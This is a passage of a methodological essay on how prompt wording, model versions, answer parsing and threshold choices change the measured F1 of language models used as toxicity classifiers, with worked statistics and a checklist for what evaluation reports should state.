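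The researcher should save the raw answer and the label for every text, because most of the checks below can't be done with F1 scores alone. If the models return scores, they can also calculate AUROC, or F1 at a matched flag rate, for each combination of model and prompt. This shows whether a prompt changed a model's discrimination or only its threshold.

The model version has to stay the same too. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) tested hate-speech detection with several dated versions of the same GPT models and found that performance differed considerably between them. One version classified insults against anti-vaxxers as identity hate, while another classified them only as toxic. If a researcher ran prompt 1 in spring and prompt 2 in autumn under the same model name, and the provider had switched that name to a new version without notice, the effect of the update would look like an effect of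 the prompt.

Finally, the researcher should repeat some of the combinations unchanged to measure rerun variation. In the example, testing two models with four prompts on 1,000 comments takes 8,000 requests. Two extra runs of one prompt per model would add 4,000.

### How certain is B's lead?

B's lead averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.080 across the four prompts. Dividing by the square root of 4 gives a standard error of 0.040. With four prompts, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18, so the margin is about ±0.13. Over all prompts of this kind, B could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 worse to 0.14 better. If the lead kept varying this much, the researcher would need about 250 prompts to reduce the margin to 0.01.

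A variance-components model describes where the variation comes from:

F1 = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is how much more accurate a model is across all prompts, and the prompt effect is how much a prompt raises accuracy across all models. The interaction is whatever difference remains for a particular pairing of model and prompt, such as when prompt 2 raises model A's accuracy but lowers model B's. Noise includes variation between reruns and chance in which texts are in the test set.

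In the example, the squared distances of the eight scores from their overall average of 0.645 add up to 0.0108. The difference between the models' averages accounts for 0.0002 of this (about 2%), differences between the prompts' averages for 0.0009 (8%), and the interaction between model and prompt for the other 0.0097 (90%). Prompts that raise A's score tend to lower B's (the correlation is −0.96), so results from a single prompt cannot rank the two models.

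These percentages describe the eight scores. Estimating the variance that would recur with new prompts takes another step, because the interaction also makes the averages differ by chance. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom (1, 3 and 3) gives mean squares of 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0032. Then

interaction variance = 0.0032

prompt variance = (0.0003 − 0.0032) / 2 models = −0.0015

model variance = (0.0002 − 0.0032) / 4 prompts = −0.0008

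A variance can't be negative, so the last two estimates are reported as zero. In the example, the zero for the model variance means that the scores contain no evidence that either model is better in general. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) also sets negative estimates to zero in a larger crossed design, but only after solving for all the components. Restricted maximum likelihood, the usual software method, gives the same estimates when the design is balanced and none of them are negative. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) uses this equivalence to analyze seven models' scores of the same texts.

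With only one F1 for each combination, the interaction can't be separated from noise. If the test set had 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic, the choice of comments alone would give an F1 of 0.64 a standard error of about 0.04, or a variance of 0.0016. This sampling noise could account for up to half of the apparent interaction. With 10,000 comments, it could account for about 5%. Variation between reruns is often smaller. If its standard deviation were 0.01, it would account for 3% of the apparent interaction.

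The same model shows how to spend a budget. If both models get the same k prompts and each combination is run r times,

variance of the average lead = 2 × interaction variance / k + 2 × noise variance / (k × r)

Because both models got the same prompts, the prompt effect drops out, which is the main statistical benefit of crossing. More reruns reduce only the second term of the formula, so they can't make up for having too few prompts. The formula treats the noise as independent between runs, but the part of the noise that comes from the texts falls only with more texts.

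Testing on more texts may not improve reliability much. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a study of measurements taken from inside language models, the model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance. The measurement's reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test items would have raised it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would have raised it to 0.541.

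### Treating prompts as fixed or random

The margin of ±0.13 assumes that the four prompts are a random sample of the prompts a sensible researcher might write, which makes the prompt a random effect. If the researcher cares only about these four, for instance because a moderation team uses all of them, the prompt is a fixed effect. Differences between the prompts are then part of the result, and the uncertainty in the average lead comes only from the texts and reruns.

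*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompts as random and models as fixed, because people usually choose models deliberately and don't want to generalize to all models. This seems right for most comparisons of classifiers, since a researcher who wants to know whether model B is better than model A isn't sampling from a population of models.

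An interval that leaves out variation between prompts can become less reliable as the dataset grows. Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, by having language models judge the same pairs. The target was the average result over three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 pairs, the usual 95% interval from a single judge and prompt contained the target only 78% of the time, because more data had narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and prompt, which differed from the average.

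Prompts can be treated as random draws from one population only if they measure the same thing. Messing requires them to share the rubric, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. By this rule, a yes/no question and a 0–100 rating should not be pooled, and neither should prompts with different definitions of toxicity. The researcher can still compare them as separate, fixed conditions, using several wordings of each.

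Prompts built by combining a few choices aren't independent draws either. The 36 prompts in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* paired each of six versions of one part with each of six versions of another. Treating them as 36 unrelated prompts gave a reliability of 0.629, while accounting for the pairing gave 0.257. The 16 toxicity prompts of Atreja and colleagues have a similar structure, combining four choices with two options each.

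Even separately written prompts are rarely a random sample. One person's paraphrases probably resemble one another more than prompts by different researchers would, so intervals over prompts are likely to be somewhat too narrow. Asking several people to each write a prompt from the same task description would help.

### Bootstrapping F1 over texts and prompts

F1 isn't an average of scores for individual texts, so the simple formula for the standard error of an average doesn't apply. A bootstrap avoids the problem by recalculating F1 on many resampled versions of the data:

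1. Draw as many texts as the test set contains, with replacement, so that some texts appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for all models and prompts.
2. Draw as many prompts as the experiment used, also with replacement, and use the same draw for both models.
3. For each model and drawn prompt, count the true positives, false positives and false negatives on the drawn texts and calculate F1.
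4. Average each model's F1 over the drawn prompts and subtract one average from the other.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times or so. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences are the ends of a 95% interval.

If the prompts are fixed, step 2 is unnecessary and each prompt is used once. If the study compares tuned models, the repetition should include the tuning, since a different sample of development texts might have led to a different prompt.

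*Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluations, warns that this percentile method can be biased for small samples or skewed measures, and offers a version that adjusts for bias and skew. The small sample here is usually the set of prompts. In the example, resampling the four prompts alone gives an interval from −0.06 to 0.07, about half as wide as the interval of −0.12 to 0.14 calculated above. Four prompts can't represent the variety of possible prompts, and resampling them doesn't add variety. With fewer than about ten prompts, it is safer to calculate the lead for each prompt and use the t-based interval.

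### Choosing prompts and thresholds on held-out texts

To compare models after tuning, the researcher should split the labelled texts into a development set and a test set. The researcher tries the same number of candidate prompts for each model on the development set and, if the model returns scores, searches for a threshold in the same way. The researcher then runs each model on the test set with the prompt and any threshold that performed best on the development set.

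Skipping the split inflates the result because the highest of several scores is partly due to chance. Suppose that all the prompts are equally good and that each F1 has a standard error of 0.04, as on the test set of 1,000 comments above. The best score would be up to 0.04 too high on average with four prompts, and up to 0.10 too high with 100. The actual inflation is smaller because the prompts are scored on the same texts, so they share some of the same random error. Still, A's advantage of 0.02 at its best prompt could easily come from this effect and needs checking on new texts.

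Mizrahi and colleagues also advise testing the winning prompt on a new sample. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead calculates intervals that account for having selected the best prompt. In its simulations with at least 500 items, the coverage of its 95% intervals was within 0.6 percentage points of 95%. This method could be useful when there are too few human labels for a separate test set, but splitting the labels is easier to explain and harder to get wrong.

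The highest-scoring prompt may also change with the sample. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top prompt frequently changed between evaluations, especially with small evaluation budgets. It recommends choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the score minus a margin for uncertainty. For example, if 10% of comments were toxic, a prompt with an F1 of 0.70 on 200 comments would have a lower bound of about 0.54. A prompt with an F1 of 0.68 on 1,000 comments would have a lower bound of about 0.61, so it would be the better choice.

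### Why shares of variance differ between studies

The share of variance that a study attributes to the prompt depends on everything else in the experiment, so shares from different studies are not directly comparable. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of refusals, the choice of model explained 91% of the variation in d′, while in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, the model's share was 0.8%. This difference does not show that prompts hardly matter in one field and dominate in the other.

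Suppose the researcher adds a third model, C, that scores 0.30 with every prompt:

| | Models A and B | Models A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2% | 97% |
| Prompt | 8% | less than 1% |
| Interaction | 90% | 3% |

The scores of A and B are the same as before, and choosing between them is just as hard. But because C is so much worse, the model now seems to explain nearly all the variation in scores. For the same reason, a study that compares models of very different sizes will tend to find a large model share.

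The choice of prompts matters just as much. Messing tested three models on exam questions with four prompts, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the prompts. Together, the effects involving prompts made up 2.7% of the variance of the average accuracy. A fifth prompt didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, so the token limit cut off many answers before they gave a letter. Messing excluded this prompt, but including it and counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

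The prompt's share of the variance also depends on whether it includes interactions. When Messing had three models judge whether chatbot answers were safe, the wording of the judging prompt explained less than 0.5% of the variance by itself, but the interaction between prompt and judge explained another 12.4%, because different wordings made different judges stricter. Reporting only the first figure would therefore make wording seem irrelevant. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) finds a small prompt share even with interactions included, but it compared only three prompting strategies, so the result may not apply to others.

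Standard deviations on the original scale are easier to interpret. In the example, the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.057 in F1 whether or not C is tested alongside A and B. This figure also depends on the choice of prompts, but a reader can compare it directly with the difference between two models.

### Methods for testing many prompts

Testing every model with hundreds of prompts on thousands of texts is expensive, and several methods reduce the cost. They answer slightly different questions.

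Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced FormatSpread in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* to estimate the gap between the best and worst accuracy over a set of prompt formats. A set of rules generates formats that mean the same thing, varying details such as capital letters, separators, spacing and option numbering but not the words of the instruction. The method keeps an estimate of each format's accuracy, with its uncertainty. To find the best format, it repeatedly draws a random value from every estimate, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new texts and updates that format's estimate, so bad formats soon stop receiving texts. Half the requests go to this search and half to a corresponding search for the worst format. With 320 formats and 51,200 requests, the estimated gap was within one percentage point of the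 true gap, compared with four points when every format got the same number of texts.

Across 53 tasks, the median difference in GPT-3.5's accuracy between the best and worst of 320 formats was 6.4 points. Changing the format can also change which model scores higher. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under another format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant over the texts, so a significance test on texts alone cannot show whether a lead would hold under another format.

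The spread can only grow as the researcher adds formats, which is a weakness in a summary measure. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would increase the spread by at least five points for about 17% of tasks. Spreads from studies with different numbers of prompts therefore aren't comparable.

Mizrahi and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions. They used GPT-3.5 to write about 5,000 paraphrases for tasks from two benchmarks, and took paraphrases that other researchers had written by hand for a third. People checked GPT-3.5's paraphrases and found 84% to 90% of them correct. Removing the incorrect ones hardly changed the ranking of the models, which suggests that automatic paraphrases are good enough for this purpose. For toxicity, I would still check them by hand, since a paraphrase can easily change how rude a comment has to be to count as toxic.

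They summarized the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every prompt ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. In the example it is exactly 0, because two prompts favor each model. Across their tasks, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.91. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for the highest accuracy with their best prompts, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15 across all prompts. They tested each prompt on only 100 texts, however, so some of the disagreement is chance.

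PromptEval, from Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates the whole distribution of scores over a set of prompts. The median describes a typical prompt, the 5th percentile an inexperienced user's and the 95th an expert's. The method tests each prompt on only a few texts, spread so that all prompts and all texts get about equal use. It then fits a model from educational testing, in its simplest form

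chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality of prompt − difficulty of text))

and uses it to fill in the missing answers. On a large set of exam questions, this gave accurate percentiles for 100 prompts at the cost of testing two prompts in full. Extreme percentiles needed more data than the median.

Neither FormatSpread nor PromptEval works directly with F1, because both rely on each text being simply right or wrong. PromptEval's formula also fits toxicity poorly. It assumes that a better prompt makes every text easier, but a prompt that makes a model flag more comments makes toxic comments easier and harmless ones harder. A natural adaptation would be to predict whether the model flags a comment, replacing the quality of the prompt with its tendency to produce flags and the difficulty of the text with how harmless it looks. The researcher could then estimate the true-positive rate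 t and the false-positive rate f for each prompt and, with prevalence π, calculate

F1 = 2πt / (π(1 + t) + (1 − π)f)

Newer methods deal more with planning and uncertainty. Messing's method uses a small crossed pilot to estimate the variance components and predict whether adding prompts, judges or reruns would reduce the error most. For the safety judgments, going from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% but take nine times as many model calls. The full experiment, with five prompts, three judges and eight reruns, would cut it by only another 5% and take 120 times as many calls as the single-prompt, single-judge design.

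*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) gives each model a range of possible ranks instead of a single place. In its simulations, when some of the models were tied, bootstrap intervals meant to be right 98% of the time were right only about 78–86% of the time, while a more cautious method was right about 99% of the time. Models A and B are close enough that bootstrap intervals for their ranks may also be unreliable.

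### Sensitivity that comes from parsing and scoring

Some apparent prompt effects come from how answers are scored rather than from the model's judgment. If a prompt leads a model to answer "This comment is quite rude" and the scoring program accepts only "yes" or "no", the program may count a correct answer as wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording arises this way.

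They tested seven models with 12 prompts on six benchmarks. For multiple-choice questions, the original scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options. The alternative was to let the model write an answer and have another model decide whether it matched the correct one. On a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under the original scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the alternative, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the second method, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation over 12 prompts. It may be a slip for 0.017.)

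The rankings of four open models also became more stable. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings under different prompts:

| | Original scoring | Another model checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

This is strong evidence that the scoring caused much of the instability, but a correlation of 0.50 is still low. When people checked a sample of the answers, they found that 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some of the 12 prompts and incorrectly under others. The benchmarks also have definite correct answers, which toxicity judgments often lack.

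The objection applies to some of the older evidence. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on two of their three benchmarks. When Sclar and colleagues scored answers by matching their text, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least five points, but the share fell to 11% when they compared the probabilities of the options instead. Hate-speech studies can have the same problem. In *Hatevolution* (2025), DeepSeek LLM 7B gave an answer in the expected form for only 0.54% of the texts in one benchmark, so its macro F1 of 0.375 there is almost useless as a measure of how well it recognizes hate speech.

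However, parsing can't explain most of the effects in the toxicity experiments. PaLM2 and ChatGPT gave almost no unusable toxicity answers in the 16-prompt study. Even if all of ChatGPT's unclear answers under Li and colleagues' first yes/no wording counted as "no", its flag rate would still be about 14 points lower under the second wording.

To check for parsing effects, a researcher can record the share of unusable answers for every combination of model and prompt, then calculate F1 with those answers counted first as "no" and then as "yes". If the ranking changes, a second program or a person should read the unusable answers without seeing the gold labels, because a reader who knows the correct label might interpret a vague answer too generously. But if a platform will use the original parser, the F1 for that system should include the parser's failures, since they affect the performance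 users will get.

### Do hate-speech rankings flip between studies?

Many studies disagree about which model is best at detecting hate speech, but there is little evidence that differences in prompts cause the disagreement. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems and found that the choice of system greatly affected how the same content was classified. Systems could differ in this way even if every study ranked them in the same order.

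The choice of test set can change which classifier ranks higher. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (2025) found that prompted language models did worse than trained classifiers on most sets of real posts in eight languages, but generalized better on artificial sentences written to test specific abilities. Two studies that used different kinds of text could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which approach is better, and both be right. But *Hatevolution* found positive correlations between the model rankings on four English hate-speech benchmarks that emphasize different aspects of hate speech, so complete reversals don't seem to be the norm.

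The toxicity benchmark of Atil and colleagues has a reversal on the same texts:

| | F1, direct answer | F1, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Llama 3.1 8B moves from last place in the first column to first place in the second. With 982 test texts, each F1 has a margin of error of about ±0.03, so the four models are nearly tied in the first column. Sonnet scores lower in the second column mostly because it finds fewer toxic texts. Its recall fell from 0.83 to 0.67, while Llama 8B's fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. The d′ values implied by the published precision and recall are between 1.2 and 1.3 for all four models when they reason first, so Llama 8B's first place is little evidence that it recognizes toxicity better than the others.

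Evidence from related tasks also suggests that reversals happen mainly between similar models. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models by how often they gave harmful answers, using 12 versions of the judge model's prompt. On average, two versions put only about 5% of the pairs of models in different orders. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, and most reversals were among the models in the middle. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), two versions put roughly 41% of the pairs in different orders on one question-answering task. That test had four models and only 100 samples per task, so small differences between models and chance probably both contributed.

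When two published hate-speech studies rank the same models differently, they usually differ in their texts, gold labels, model versions and parsing rules as well as their prompts. To find out whether the prompts caused the different rankings, a researcher would have to run both studies' prompts on both datasets with the same model versions.

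## What an evaluation report should state

A reader can catch most prompt effects with a few extra numbers, but researchers often leave those numbers out.

### What researchers report now

Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that test language models as labelers of social science texts or give advice on using them. Of these, 85 recommend the practice, at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 disregard validation. At least 32 of those 48 did compare models' labels with existing datasets, because 77 of the 93 papers did so. "Disregard" therefore probably means that they don't tell readers to test the model again on their own texts, as though a good score with one prompt on one dataset would carry over.

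In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals to see how researchers use the method in finished studies. They found 27 papers that used a language model to measure a social concept, with 50 measurement tasks in total.

| | Tasks, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Named the concept in a word or short phrase, without a definition | 29 |
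| Put a detailed definition in the prompt | 4 |
| Reported how they turned the model's answers into labels | 6 |
| Compared the results with human labels or survey answers | 30 |
| Reported no validation | 8 |

The papers also handled missing answers differently. One discarded texts that triggered the provider's content filter, and another repeated the request until the model gave a number. In a toxicity study, the filter would probably block some of the worst comments, so discarding them would make a forum look more civil than it is.

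Some of the human checks were very small. In one, researchers labelled 50 of 68,000 posts. If 8% of posts were toxic, a random sample of 50 would contain about four toxic ones. With exactly four, measured recall could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

Researchers who use language models as judges of other models' text also often skip the human check. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation and found 679 that used such a judge. Only 254 of these (37%) compared it with human ratings. The abstract's figure of under 8% is a share of all 3,334 papers, most of which used no judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* repeats the 8% as if it were a share of only the papers that used a judge, which makes human checks look much rarer than they are.

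Even 37% is low, because many of the other papers could easily have compared their model judge with human ratings. Another 179 papers had both but didn't compare them, and in 76% of those, the people and the judge had rated at least one of the same qualities.

### The reporting list

Each item below lets a reader catch a particular error.

| What to state | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| The full prompt and the instructions given to the human raters | The model and the raters applied different definitions |
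| The answer format | A yes/no question with no adjustable threshold competed against a score with a tuned one |
| The parsing rule and the number of unusable answers | F1 is low because the program misread answers, or high because it dropped the hard texts |
| The model's exact release, provider, settings and dates of use | A model update looks like a prompt effect |
| How many prompts the researcher tried and how they chose one | The best score is partly luck |
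| The threshold and the texts used to choose it | The researcher fitted the threshold to the test set |
| The counts of right and wrong labels in each class | Many false positives or missed texts hide behind a good average |
| Prevalence and how the researcher sampled the texts | A difference between datasets looks like a difference between models |
| The flag rate | The model flags far more or fewer texts than people do |
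| Which F1 | Weighted F1 makes a classifier that finds little look good |
| Results for every prompt and for a rerun | A lead depends on one wording or on chance |
| The number of raters, their agreement and the rule for combining their votes | Readers expect an F1 that people don't reach either |

The most useful item is the confusion matrix, which counts the toxic texts flagged, the toxic texts missed, the other texts flagged and the other texts not flagged. Readers can use these four counts to calculate precision, recall, prevalence, the flag rate, d′ and every version of F1, and to check the paper's arithmetic.

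Researchers who use the labels to compare groups should give the four counts for each group, because totals would hide a problem like Claude Haiku's extra false positives deep in a thread.

*Depth and Autonomy* (2025) scores how precisely a report names its model on a scale from 0 to 3. A phrase like "an LLM" scores 0, a family such as "GPT" scores 1, an exact name such as "GPT-4o-mini" scores 2, and a name with its release, such as "gpt-4-1106-preview", scores 3. Readers need the release to know exactly which model produced the labels.

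Researchers should publish the raters' instructions as well as the prompt, so that readers can see what changed between them. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) points out that people rarely copy a codebook into a prompt word for word.

Liu suggests summarizing the effect of wording by reporting the average agreement between pairs of equivalent prompts. Liu calls this inter-prompt reliability, after the inter-rater reliability that researchers already report for human raters. Calculating it doesn't require gold labels, but when toxicity is rare, the researcher should also report a chance-corrected measure such as Krippendorff's alpha.

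Agreement among the human raters helps a reader judge whether an F1 of 0.6 is poor or about as good as a person's. High agreement doesn't make a model's labels safe to use, however. Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk that a model's labels would lead to a wrong conclusion.

### The same test reported in two ways

Here is an invented toxicity test as a paper might usually report it:

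> We used ExampleLM to classify 2,000 comments as toxic or non-toxic. It achieved an F1 of 0.93, which shows that language models can detect toxicity reliably without training data.

And here is a full report of the same test:

> We drew 2,000 comments at random from a news site's archive. Five raters labelled each one using the definition in our prompt, and we call a comment toxic if at least three of them did. This gives 160 toxic comments (8%). The raters' Krippendorff's alpha is 0.48. We used ExampleLM 2, release 2026-09-01, through the developer's service on October 5 and 6, 2026, at temperature 0 and with reasoning off. Five colleagues each wrote a prompt that contains the same definition and asks for a rating from 0 to 100. We tried all five prompts with thresholds of 50, 60, 70 and 80 on 500 other comments, 40 of them toxic. Prompt 2 with a threshold of 60 had the highest F1 (0.66),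 so we chose it before running the test. It reads: "Toxic means rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. How toxic is this comment, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely)? Reply with the number only." Our program reads the first whole number from 0 to 100 in each answer. Fourteen answers to prompt 2 contained none, and we counted them as non-toxic. Counting them as toxic would also give an F1 of 0.62. Prompt 2 has an F1 of 0.62 for the toxic class, with a 95% interval over comments of 0.56 to 0.67. A second run changed 24 of its 2,000 labels. With a threshold of 60, the five prompts have a mean F1 of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The supplement contains every prompt, answer and gold label.

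| Prompt | Toxic flagged, of 160 | Others flagged, of 1,840 | Flag rate | Precision | Recall | Toxic-class F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 120 | 11.6% | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| 2 (chosen) | 116 | 100 | 10.8% | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 128 | 220 | 17.4% | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 96 | 64 | 8.0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 104 | 80 | 9.2% | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

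Both reports describe the same labels. The 0.93 is the weighted F1 for prompt 2, and a classifier that flagged nothing would have scored 0.88. The short report contains nothing false, except arguably its conclusion, but readers can't tell from it that nearly half of the model's flags are wrong.

The table also shows why prompt 3 has a low score. Its AUROC is close to the others', so the model ranks comments about as well with this prompt, but at a threshold of 60 it flags more than twice as many comments as there are toxic ones. Under the bell-curve model, a stricter threshold would raise prompt 3's F1 to about 0.59. A reader who saw only the five F1 scores might wrongly conclude that prompt 3's wording makes the model much worse at telling toxic comments from the rest.

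Prompt 2 catches 72.5% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5.4% of the others. Someone who wants to use it on a different forum can use these rates to estimate how well it would do there. If the rates stayed the same on a forum where 2% of comments are toxic, its F1 would be about 0.33, and roughly four out of five flags would be wrong.

The full report is several times longer, which is a problem in a paper with a page limit. The table and the prompt could go in an appendix, but the toxic-class F1, the prevalence and the average over prompts should stay next to the main claim.

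### What official guidance asks for

The official guidance from 2026 does not bind researchers who evaluate content classifiers. In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary.

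The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 warns that a statistical analysis may miss variation caused by the prompt's format. It also encourages evaluators to document their settings, consider publishing results for individual test items, and qualify their claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting, and to recommend that evaluators reword prompts and report how much performance changes. Its evidence comes from AI agents that carry out tasks, but the requests suit classifiers just as well, since a single run with a single prompt can't show how much results vary between runs or between wordings.

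*Best Practice* (2026) gives the most specific advice on prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published it in July. It recommends that evaluators who adjust a prompt record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. They should also record discarded settings, the model version and the provider, and save the prompt templates and full logs. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different capabilities, for instance if one compresses it to save memory.

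The guidance also tells evaluators to tune prompts on separate data, and calls failing to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. This split would work badly for most toxicity studies. With 1,000 labelled comments, 8% of them toxic, the final test would have about 250 comments, of which 20 would be toxic. For a classifier like the one in the sample report, the margin on F1 would be about ±0.16. The guidance adds that the absolute size of the sets matters more than the percentages. A researcher with a handful of prompts should roughly reverse the split and keep most of the labels for the test, as in the sample report.

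Guidance differs on how much of the prompt search researchers should report. Baumann and colleagues want them to report every combination they tested. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* calls it unrealistic to ask for all attempted prompts. It instead asks researchers to explain how they arrived at the final prompt, what they changed along the way, and what effect the changes had. It concedes that this explanation won't stop anyone from picking a prompt for its results.

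Keeping a full list of prompts is fairly easy, because the program that sends them can save each one with its score. Early attempts in a chat window are harder to track, but a researcher can at least publish every prompt they ran on labelled texts, since only those prompts' scores could have influenced the final choice. The paper needs only the number of prompts and a link to the file.

Journals could require authors to follow such advice. Desai and colleagues urge journals to write explicit guidelines for measurements made with language models. They compare this with survey research, where readers expect to see the questions and the sampling method. They describe the norms as still emerging, so for now reviewers who want the confusion matrix usually have to ask for it.

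### Which advice suits which purpose

Five common recommendations for dealing with prompt effects protect against different errors, although they are often presented as rival solutions to one problem.

| Advice | Best suited to | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detailed codebook | Applying a fixed policy | Time to write and test it | Layout and answer format still change labels |
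| Several prompts | Claims about how good a model is | One more run over the test set per prompt | All the prompts share an error |
| Several models | Checking that a finding doesn't depend on one model | One more run over the whole corpus per model | All the models share an error |
| Preregistration | Testing a hypothesis | Less freedom to improve the method later | The planned prompt is a bad one |
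| More human labels | Estimating a share, a trend or a group difference | Several people's time for every text | The margin of error is too wide |

A platform that enforces its own rules should start with the codebook, because it needs the model to apply one particular definition. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, agreement with people on toxicity rose from an alpha of 0.910 with the shortest prompts to 0.941 with the longest. But because definitions can also lower accuracy, Desai and colleagues conclude that the prompt doesn't always have to include a precise one. The paper must still state the definition so that readers can check whether the labels match it.

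A report that claims one model is better than another should test both with several prompts, because the ranking under one codebook could change under another. This takes relatively few requests, since the researcher runs the prompts only on the test set. Running five prompts on 2,000 comments takes 10,000 requests per model, while labeling a corpus of 100,000 comments once takes 100,000.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found that the choice of model was the largest source of variation, which is a reason to use several models. This costs more if each has to label the whole corpus. If the models lead to different findings, the researcher learns that the result depends on the model, which is important to know. If they lead to the same finding, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because models often share errors, as they did with the word "you".

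Camuffo and colleagues combine these ideas in a protocol that sets separate budgets for prompts, repeated samples and models. The budgets multiply, so three of each would take 27 requests per text, or 2.7 million for a corpus of 100,000. That may be worthwhile for a few hundred business plans, but for a large set of comments it would make more sense to run every combination on only a sample. Camuffo and colleagues also advise against using language models where the concept is contested and experts' disagreement is meaningful, or where labels depend on cultural judgment. Interpreted strictly, this advice would rule out a lot of toxicity research. A milder interpretation is that researchers should publish the share of raters who called each comment toxic along with the majority label.

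Preregistration costs almost no money and prevents researchers from picking the prompt that gives the result they want. Honest mistakes can still occur, such as the false rise in toxicity that appeared with all seven of Yue and Vance's Haiku prompts.

Of the five, only human labels can reveal an error that every prompt and every model shares. For a study whose conclusion depends on the labels, a random human-labelled sample is therefore the first thing to pay for, even if that means fewer prompts. Baumann and colleagues recommend relying on human labels alone when a false discovery would be the worst outcome, such as when a paper claims a new effect. This is sensible for a large effect, but detecting a small one may require a corrected estimate that combines human labels with those of an accurate model.

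### A version for a small team

A team that can test only a few prompts can still report most of the list, because many of the items need no further testing, only space in the report. After running the test, the team already has the prompt, the parsing rule, the model release and the four counts.

A team could take 500 random comments and have three people label each one, for a total of 1,500 human judgments. Two or three team members should each write a prompt using the same definition and answer format. Before seeing any results, the team picks one as the main prompt and, if it asks for a rating, fixes the threshold. Running three prompts once on the sample and the main one a second time takes 2,000 requests. The team then needs to run only the main prompt on the full corpus.

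The team shouldn't use this sample to find the best prompt. If 8% of the comments are toxic, the sample contains about 40 toxic ones and the margin on F1 is around ±0.12, which is usually too wide to separate three decent prompts. If the team fixes the main prompt in advance, it also doesn't have to set aside labels for tuning. The other two prompts are there to show how much the result depends on the wording.

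If the team can't afford human labels, it can't report F1, but it can still run the three prompts on 500 comments, which takes 1,500 requests, and report their flag rates and pairwise agreement. Suppose the prompts flag 8%, 9% and 17% of the comments. The team then knows that it can't estimate the forum's share of toxic comments to within a factor of two. Similar flag rates would be less informative, since all three prompts could be wrong in the same direction.
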